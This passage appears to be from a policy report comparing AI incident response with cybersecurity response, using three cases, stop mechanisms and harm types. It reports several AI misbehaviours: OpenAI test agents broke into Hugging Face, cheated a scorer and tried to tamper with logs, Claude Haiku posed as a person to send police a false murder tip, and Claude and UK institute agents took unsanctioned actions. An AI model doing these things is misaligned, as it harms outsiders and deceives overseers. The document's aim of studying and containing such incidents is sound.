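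A week had passed since the intrusion ended, and the agents had been active for most of it. Victims of ordinary attacks expect this, because attackers usually stay at large. Here the operator could have stopped the attack and would have wanted to, so identifying the operator was the quickest way to contain the agents. That happened by accident, through an exchange about passwords.

Containing the model took longer than containing the break-in. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version in use and shut it down. Companies often lose track of servers in the same way, so the response cycle includes keeping an inventory.

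OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, and is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developer did not intend. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response and who may halt a run. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own estimate. On 27 June, the problem was that staff received an alert and let the test continue.

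### Who investigated, and with what powers

Forensic specialists could establish how the agents got in and what they took. Both companies did this work, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. But cyber response has no established method for explaining why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to study that question.

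Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR staff members investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept cheated answers, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's July statement had described models intent on finding the solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is mainly trying to fool the scorer. The tampering attempts also concern investigators, who depend on logs, although OpenAI says that none it observed changed the records its monitors use.

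The terms of the investigation were narrow. The three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to their full report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted under the same title. OpenAI could redact the text, though the researchers say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones for the "motives" behind them, with independent researchers either leading or reviewing the investigation.

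State attorneys general have more power than METR and Redwood, which depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November.

California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not hacking law, so it need not prove that anyone intended a break-in. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay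 penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also mentioned the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

According to Xinhua, California says in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. No court has tested the claim, and the two sides may count incidents differently. If the claim is right, voluntary disclosure had made public about a third of the incidents.

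### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's alert, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the model posed as a person who might know something about the case.

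The police system marked the tip as spam, and nothing more happened for weeks. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was sent.

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers the tip and other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

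Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting an AI agent's fake tip about an unsolved homicide "unacceptable" and told the Associated Press that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials later met Anthropic's representatives.

Nothing in this incident would clearly have triggered a cyber response. The model filled in the website's public form without stealing a password or altering a record. Anthropic's log would have looked like that of a successful run, in which the model received a web page, came up with a task and completed it. Only someone who read the message and considered who would receive it could have seen the problem.

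Better monitoring for break-ins might not have helped in Haiku's case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has built to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Haiku had not escaped, and Anthropic had sent it onto the web.

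Containment also worked differently in this case. Anthropic could stop the model from sending more messages, but it could not take back the one the police already had. In a cyber incident, notification accompanies the technical repair, but here the only remedy was to tell the police that the message was false, which took eleven and a half weeks.

The tip did little harm because the police spam filter happened to catch it, and Anthropic had no part in that. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives could have followed it, or questioned an innocent person, until Anthropic noticed.

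### The three cases and the response cycle

The table follows the cycle from preparation to the investigation afterwards.

| Step | Spies using Claude | Break-in at Hugging Face | False tip in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Anthropic had a team for investigating misuse. | Both companies had responders on call. Hugging Face had no vetted AI model for forensic work, and OpenAI had no protocol for misaligned agents. | Anthropic let a model act on live websites without a check that would catch a harmful message. |
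| Detection | Worked, after an unknown delay. The developer of the attackers' tool noticed. | Hugging Face took about two days. OpenAI had warnings from May but did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. | Failed for weeks, because nothing looked like a fault. |
| Triage | Worked. Anthropic mapped the operation in ten days. | Worked at Hugging Face, with the help of AI. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. | The police filed the tip as spam without knowing its source. |
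| Notification | Anthropic told victims and authorities at its own discretion, and the public after about two months. | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public by 16 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July. | Anthropic told the police after 81 days. |
| Containment | Anthropic banned the accounts. Victims had to secure their own networks. | Hugging Face ended the intrusion. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July and shut down the last known version of the model on 29 July. | Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the live internet, but could not recall the message. |
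| Eradication and recovery | Ordinary work, which fell to the victims. | Both companies rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. Fixing the agents' behaviour had no counterpart in the cycle. | No counterpart, because every system was intact. |
| Investigation | Anthropic investigated and coordinated with authorities. | Both companies, outside security specialists, METR, Redwood Research and California. | Anthropic investigated, and police officials met its representatives. |

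## Who is affected, and whose expertise does the response need?

The false tip in July harmed the Philadelphia police, but they had nothing to repair. A company they had no dealings with owned the model that sent the tip and held the log needed to explain it. The hospital group in the ransomware example suffered far more but was much better placed to respond, because it owned the broken machines, could read their logs and could switch them off.

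Cyber incidents also harm people who can do little about them, such as patients whose files attackers copy from a hospital. But the hospital is a victim too and wants the attack to end, so its interests mostly match the patients'. An AI incident may harm only outsiders, while the company that controls the system loses nothing.

### Victims who cannot see the cause

A person whose loan application fails may never learn that an AI system rejected it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the developer, the cloud provider and the firms that build on a model each see only some of the signs of harm. When the effects are diffuse, developers and operators may notice nothing, and detection depends on the people affected, who may complain to the operator, the police or a newspaper. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3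 per cent of incidents. The share is probably higher for harms such as bad medical advice, which are harder to detect with software than an outage is.

Responders can know that an AI system was involved in an incident without knowing what went wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial advice firm that uses another company's AI assistant. For several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and then it makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to adapt the model, planted a false entry in the documents it uses, or hidden instructions in its input. A model update or a weak check on payments could also be the cause.

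The firm has the logs, the prompts, the document store and the payment records. It can show that the false entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the payment checks ran as configured, but it cannot look inside the model. The developer can inspect the model and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. A regulator starts with only the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It experiments on a substitute model, reaches a low-confidence conclusion, and then learns that the developer has already updated the original. The clients who lost money would presumably have even less evidence, perhaps a few messages and a bank statement.

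Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the party first affected in an AI incident often has the least access to the evidence that best explains the cause. Ransomware victims have better access, because most of the traces are on their own servers.

The outsiders affected can also be organisations, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents broke in. In a self-check for companies, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test. The plan should set out whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers.

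### Who can see what, and who can switch it off

The table shows the usual position for a model that its developer runs as an online service. One company can occupy several rows, as OpenAI did in July when it was both developer and operator.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's internals, its training data and the activity it logs on its service | The model, for one account or for everyone |
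| Operator | Its own instructions, the agent's logs and the tools the agent used | The agent's access to tools, and its own use of the model |
| Cloud or data-centre provider | Accounts, network traffic and computing load | Servers and power, including for unrelated work on the same machines |
| Affected third party | The harm, and any traces on its own systems | The agent's way into those systems, if there is one |
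| Public | Press reports, public databases and whatever companies disclose | Nothing directly |
| Developer's home government | What the developer reports or the law lets officials demand | Whatever its laws allow, usually by ordering a company to act |
| Foreign government | Harm at home and the model's outward behaviour | Usually only sale or use within its own territory |

The developer's row is very different for an open-weight model. The developer may not see how people use the model, and it cannot withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

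No party can stop a running AI agent and all its effects alone, because there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places to halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms usually run the program and the model. If the developer stops the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If the operator shuts down the program, someone can restart it elsewhere.

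The hospital's incident handler could isolate forty machines on her own authority, but EU law divides the equivalent power over a high-risk AI system among four parties. The person overseeing the system can interrupt it, and the operator must suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. The developer must correct, disable or withdraw a faulty system, and a national authority can step in if the companies do too little. Perez notes that the law specifies who must inform whom but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

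Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to act. If a firm puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, it takes over the provider's legal duties. The original developer may still be running the model, but it owes the new provider only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access.

How often anyone stops a harmful system is hard to measure, but Perez made an attempt using the AI Incident Database. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules mostly fixed in advance. AI was central to 1,213 of the incidents. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 stops break down as follows:

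- Private organisations, such as developers withdrawing a product, made 76.
- Government agencies ordered 58.
- Courts ordered 41.
- Platforms and cloud providers made 34.
- Technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for 32.

The database under-represents harm that somebody quietly averted, so the true rate of stopping is probably higher. The ranking is more informative than the rate, because it suggests that a response needs lawyers and officials as well as engineers. In 632 cases a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it, and Perez judged that 506 of these lacked a legal power rather than a technology. That result depends heavily on treating deepfakes as a legal problem. The pattern reversed for agents, where 30 of 35 cases lacked the technology.

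Victims have few direct powers. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, lets a person who appears in an intimate image published without consent demand its removal without going to court. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and look for identical copies. But this right applies to the platform showing the image and does not stop the image generator from producing more.

A foreign government's power over a company depends heavily on where the company does business. The European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it in the EU. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law is unsettled on whether an order can apply outside the territory of the government that issues it. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld an order for Google to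 remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in another case.

A decision to stop a model can itself affect other countries. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign users lost access to Fable for almost three weeks because of a decision in which their governments had no formal part.

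### What cyber responders bring, and what they lack

Cyber responders know how to work on an incident while it is still happening. They keep people on call at weekends, cut off access, and preserve evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt that order to AI, and say investigators should start with the memory of the chips running the model, which may change between one request and the next, and leave the training data until last.

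Responders can also prepare in familiar ways. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, warned in an abstract for the May workshop held by NIST (2026) that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their response plans. In his slides, Saul (2026) tells teams to list every account and key that an AI system uses, map where its data comes from and goes, document how it fails, and work out what they can isolate without breaking the service. A good cyber team could already do most of this, but documenting how a model fails is harder because a compromised model can appear to behave normally.

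Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) addresses its guidance partly to response teams. It warns that fixed procedures and patching are not enough for systems whose behaviour changes during operation, and that the cause of an incident can be hard to investigate even after detection.

The first skill that teams may lack is reading agent transcripts. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages before and during the July break-in, and a line that looks like routine debugging may be the point at which an agent decides to ignore a limit. Software can help find such passages, but a person still has to interpret them. The UK's AI Security Institute has released Inspect Scout, for analysing transcripts, and Transect, for following an agent's work and checking an interpretation against the record. Both are listed on the UK AISI blog.

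Responders are also used to faults they can reproduce. As Microsoft explains, they traditionally replay what happened, find the defect, patch it and show that the same input no longer causes the problem. An AI model may respond differently to the same prompt because its behaviour can depend on the model version, random sampling, the documents it retrieves and the state of its tools. Investigators therefore have to repeat a scenario many times and measure how often the fault appears.

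Checking that a fix works can take many test runs. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous payment in one run out of every hundred, and engineers believe they have fixed it. If the fix did nothing, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing 100 clean runs in a row. They would need about 300 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and that would cover only one scenario.

Cyber investigators interview staff after an incident, but AI Investigations, an anonymous online playbook, advises against interviewing an AI agent at first, because the agent's answer "will contaminate the record" and the investigators' own memory of events. The source is weak, but the advice makes sense because the agent produces its explanation after the event, and that explanation may not match whatever caused the action. A specialist in model behaviour would compare the explanation with the reasoning the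 agent wrote at the time, then rerun the task with the supposed motive removed.

Much of the missing knowledge is outside computing. In Perez's data, 51 cases of physical harm were not stopped because the necessary technology did not exist. Eighteen of these involved chatbots and similar systems, and the harm was mostly self-harm or the result of medical advice. A response team needs a clinician to judge whether such a conversation is dangerous, and a biologist to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody grow a pathogen.

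Even an incident that starts with a hacker may need experts from outside cybersecurity. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical electricity grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant. An attacker tampers with a source the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. Cyber responders could find the tampering, but only a grid engineer could identify the dangerous recommendations and what the operator must undo. Thapa and colleagues expect unclear responsibility between vendor and operator to slow the response.

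### Who has these skills

Developers have the most people who understand their models, and only they have full access to them. Expertise is scarce outside the companies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that AI forensics lacks the standards, tools and trained investigators that exist for examining disks and computer memory.

The UK's institute, UK AISI, is one of the larger public teams and reports having more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as a mix of "weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers", which is close to what AI incidents call for. However, its main work is testing models, and being able to find a weakness over several days does not mean its staff are on call when one causes harm.

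The American counterpart is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST now calls CAISSI. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI had about $15 million in funding for the year, and that the British institute had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. CAISI still has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but it lacks authority, since neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to listen to it. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June order, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. The FBI, by contrast, brings both investigators and legal powers to a cyber incident.

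Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has tried to build AI skills into a cyber team. The institute has run the CERT Coordination Center, the world's first computer security response team, since 1988. In 2023 it added an AI Security Incident Response Team, or AISIRT, to analyse threats and incidents involving AI and coordinate experts from across the university (Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*).

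AISIRT started work that August and was fully operational by October. The team borrows its structure from an ordinary response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. System administrators, network engineers and threat researchers work with machine-learning practitioners, under a leader who can explain technical findings to the people affected. The team calls in other specialists as needed. Its technical director, Lauren McIlvenny, estimated in 2024 that at least 20 per cent of this structure would have to change.

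One of the team's first lessons was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", and that mature cyber processes should evolve to support AI. This is good evidence for keeping cyber responders involved, but the team concentrates on vulnerabilities in AI systems used for defence and national security, so it presumably sees more cases of data poisoning than of chatbots encouraging self-harm. Diagnosis is hard even within that field. In *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, McIlvenny asks how to tell a design defect from data poisoning or an adversary's attack when a system starts behaving strangely.

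Governments and companies may each assume that the other has the experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a crisis exercise involving people from AI laboratories and former senior officials. The industry participants expected the officials to understand powerful AI tools and use them decisively, but the officials replied that industry were the experts. The exercise was about using AI in a crisis, not responding to an AI failure, but the same people could well meet in both situations. Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked response frameworks and playbooks, tailored to complicated AI supply chains, third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. A good playbook would at least specify in advance what expertise each side is expected to provide.

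### The developer as cause, witness and repairer

The same companies hold most of the expertise and the evidence, so a developer can cause an incident, be the main source of evidence about it and be the only party able to fix it. The dispute over Fable in June had some of these features, even though nobody had shown any harm. The US government pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but did not publish a specific national security finding. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It then trained the classifier that blocked the bypass, and full access returned.

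Anthropic may have been right on every point, but it had a commercial interest in getting its models back online, and outsiders had little independent evidence to check its account against. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments that month.

Software vendors have similar conflicts of interest. A vendor wrote the faulty code, often holds the only source code and may be the only company that can issue a patch. It also wants to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. Cybersecurity has partly dealt with this by relying less on vendors' goodwill. Researchers can study customers' copies of the software, and much of the evidence of an attack is on customers' machines. The CERT Coordination Center can notify every affected vendor, give the flaw a public identification number and publish a warning.

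A new platform called FLARE-AI brings this system to AI. Anyone can use it to report a flaw or incident in a standard format to developers, government agencies or the Software Engineering Institute, where AISIRT and the CERT Coordination Center review the reports. McIlvenny explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people often report a flaw to one vendor without checking whether other vendors' products share it, although dozens of products may run on the same underlying technology.

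FLARE-AI should work well for a jailbreak that other people can try themselves. It will help less when an agent escapes during a developer's private test, because outsiders have no copy of the model and most of the records are on the developer's servers. Users of ordinary online software have a milder form of this problem, since they also rely on the provider's logs. With AI, the provider may also change or retire the model before an investigator arrives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, timestamped record that links each observed behaviour to the exact model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. The developer would still hold most of the evidence, but investigators could check that they were examining the right model.

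Outside evaluators provide another, limited check on developers. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detecting a loss of control relies on testing before release and on monitoring by developers, with limited validation by third parties. METR and Redwood Research could study the July agents because OpenAI invited them. Some evaluators also earn money from the companies they test. Gekker and colleagues disclose that the recommendations they make could profit Irregular, which employs three of them and sells testing and auditing to AI laboratories.

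Companies cooperate more readily before anything has gone wrong. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models at the UK institute, told The Star that developers try to fix what his team finds and "actually strengthen their system with us". Fixing these weaknesses improves the product, but a developer that explains how its agents broke into another company may be giving evidence to the people suing it.

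The UK institute has since had to investigate an incident of its own. During a routine cyber test in 2026, its agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, and in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers the target relies on. As the operator, the institute too had a conflict of interest, but it also had specialists in model behaviour and no customers to lose. A hospital or wholesaler in the same position would probably have had to start by asking Anthropic.

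## How do the speed and the kind of harm differ?

An AI incident may leave little time to find the right expert. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could play out "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. This is plausible, but cyber responders have dealt with very fast and widespread incidents before, so AI incidents differ from cyber incidents only in degree on speed and spread. Some AI harm does differ in kind, because it builds up so gradually that nobody can say when it began. The difference is less clear for irreversible harm, because many cyber incidents also do permanent damage.

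### How fast AI agents work

The best measurements come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier test networks, but it didn't plant one in Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

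Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing on the test. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429.

The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The only human comparison is a rough one. Security professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the institute's earlier and weakly defended test network, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. GPT-6.2 Astra took less time than that on the harder network.

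Official deadlines fit slower attacks. Even if the victim noticed the attacker's first step, the median run would end more than eight hours before the EU's 24-hour early warning was due. Companies can be slow too. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its own agents, slightly longer than the fastest run on Zero Energy took.

Coordination between agencies takes longer still. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that CISA has no clear power to direct other agencies in an emergency. It recommends a physical operations centre for the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, partly because a large attack could disrupt the agencies' communications. Such a centre might save hours later, but whoever was on call at the attacked organisation would still make the decisions in the first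 few hours.

Low cost may matter as much as speed. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a thousand break-ins like the Zero Energy one would cost about $168,000. A national response team that can help a few dozen victims at once would have to leave most of those affected to manage alone.

Attacks outside the laboratory have been less dramatic so far. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers run freely available hacking frameworks on cheap open models. These tools search exhaustively and can find a forgotten key in minutes, but the NCSC says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to increase attackers' speed,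 scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

Defenders can use AI too, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a server, but a hospital whose defensive agent does so has caused its own incident.

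### Faster attacks before AI agents

No AI agent has matched the pace of NotPetya, Russian malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and hit companies including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy. In a demonstration that Fortune (2017) published that week, it crossed a small network within minutes of starting on one machine. Craig Williams of the technology company Cisco told Wired, as quoted by InsideHook, "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone." The damage was about $10 billion.

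Ordinary criminals have also become very fast. Many ransomware attacks involve two groups, one that breaks in and another that takes over the access and does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on a year of investigations by Google's incident response firm, Mandiant. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and systemic failures, not to AI.

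Automatic isolation can work within 22 seconds, which is too little time to convene a meeting. The hospital group used it against ransomware, and it would also help against an AI agent.

Agents do add one difficulty, because they keep trying new routes after responders close the first one. NotPetya followed the same instructions on every machine, so a defence that worked on one worked on the others. The models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks. Human hackers adapt like this too, but they need sleep and their time is expensive. An agent is slower than a worm but faster than a human crew.

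### Harm that builds up

Cyber incidents can also be slow. Across Mandiant's investigations in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days. For espionage the median was 122 days, and some intruders stayed for nearly 400. Even the longest intrusions, though, began on a particular day and ended when somebody removed the intruder.

Many AI harms don't have a beginning and end of this kind. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a set of criteria for escalating AI incidents would catch ten cases. In one, thousands of people acting independently used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, including images of children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour, according to figures from the research group AI Forensics cited in the paper.

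A responder who looked at one image from the Grok case would see a serious wrong to one person, and would recognise an emergency only by counting the images. The case still resembles an ordinary incident in that it had a recognisable peak and a single company controlled the feature.

ChatGPT's effect on its users' mental health is much harder to treat as an incident. According to Gomez and colleagues' account of OpenAI's October 2025 figures, about 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The total may be higher, because OpenAI appears to have counted suicidal thinking separately. The figure also does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some of these people would have been ill anyway and some may have turned to the chatbot because they were ill. Gomez and colleagues note that nobody can tell from a single conversation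 whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

They call this sort of harm a standing condition, meaning that it continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end and no single incident to isolate. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their view of reality, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

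The response cycle has no starting point when the harm is ongoing. If 500,000 people in distress meet the criteria for an incident this week, they will meet them next week too, and the emergency never ends. If they don't meet the criteria, nobody responds. Severity scales and reporting rules have the same problem because they are mostly designed for single events.

Cybersecurity has its own background harms, such as phishing emails and card fraud, and the way they are handled suggests an approach for AI. Banks know roughly how much fraud to expect and act when losses exceed a limit, rather than treating each stolen card as a crisis. Gomez and colleagues want to treat standing conditions in the same way, so that the trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. If the share of ChatGPT users showing these signs rose from 0.07 to 0.08 per cent, about 70,000 more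 people would be affected each week. OpenAI could notice such a change, though no individual doctor or family would.

The method depends on data that only developers have. OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things, and publish occasional snapshots instead of continuous figures. Developers would have to agree on categories of harm and then monitor them continuously before anyone could set a sensible limit. Until then, each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

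Slow harm is different in kind because, even with a good alarm, the work that follows would not look much like incident response. Fraud teams look for fraudsters, but slow harm comes from a product that is running as usual, and reducing it may mean changing how the product responds to everyone.

### One fault in many places

A single model may answer customers for a bank, renew prescriptions for a pharmacy and handle enquiries for a school. If an update makes the model too likely to accept false claims of authority, the fault reaches all three at once. The bank's assistant could then reveal a balance, the pharmacy's could approve a drug it should have refused, and the school's could give a stranger a pupil's address.

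Ordinary software can fail this way too. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time. Although there was no attacker, response teams treated the outage as their problem because systems were plainly unavailable.

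A fault in a model may be easier to fix than that. If the developer runs the model as an online service, it can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June. But withdrawal takes the model away from all the operators that were using it safely, some of which may have no substitute ready.

However, the fault is likely to be harder to recognise. In July 2024 everyone could see the crashed screens and quickly learned that others had them too. The bank, the pharmacy and the school would each see one strange mistake, worded differently and harming a different kind of person. Each would probably start by checking its own instructions to the model. They might never learn of each other's cases, and the developer might receive three complaints that seem unrelated.

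Faults can also spread from one developer's models to another's. Gomez and colleagues describe how the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, planted propaganda where AI companies would collect it as training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's claims 33 per cent of the time. No single developer could have fixed this for the others. Cyber responders handle a similar problem, flaws in shared software components, by warning every affected vendor. The spread of AI faults therefore differs from that of software flaws only in degree, although someone first has to notice that the scattered failures share a source.

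### What nobody can restore

Recovery from a cyberattack can depend on luck. NotPetya destroyed Maersk's domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that mapped its network and set the rules for access. The controllers had been copying their data to one another, but nobody had kept a separate backup. One intact copy survived in Ghana, where the connection was too slow to send it, so employees carried the drive to London, according to a Wired extract in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018). Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware gangs increasingly attacked backup systems directly to ensure that no such copy survived, leaving victims to pay or rebuild.

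Still, Maersk had a known good state to return to. Gomez and colleagues divide reversibility into four layers: containing the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical state and restoring society to how it was. The table applies these layers to a ransomware attack and three AI cases.

| Case | Contain the harm | Regain control | Restore the technical state | Restore people and society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
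| Ransomware in a hospital | Yes, by isolating machines | Yes | Yes, if a clean backup survives | Partly. Copied files stay copied, and delayed treatment can cause lasting injury |
| A model's weights released to the public | No, once others have downloaded them | Not over the copies | Nothing to restore, since the developer's own copy is intact | Depends on what people do with the copies |
| A model's help in growing a pathogen | Only by finding the person who received it | Over the model, but not the knowledge | Nothing to restore | No, if people fall ill or die |
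| A chatbot that encouraged self-harm | Yes, by changing or withdrawing the model | Yes | Nothing to restore | No, if the user is badly injured or dies |

Cyber arrangements concentrate on the first three layers. In the AI cases, most of the lasting damage is in the fourth, where a response team has few tools. But cyberattacks can also cause permanent harm, as the hospital's row shows. A leaked diagnosis cannot be made private again, and a patient can die because an ambulance had to go elsewhere. For injury to people, the difference is one of degree. In a cyberattack, injury usually follows from a broken system, and repairing the system prevents more of it, while a chatbot can injure people even when every system is intact.

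Released weights are more serious than leaked data such as a patient file, which can embarrass or expose the people in it, because whoever holds the weights can also use the model for new work, including writing malware. The copies may lose some value as better models appear, but a model that can break into networks today will still be able to break into badly maintained ones for years.

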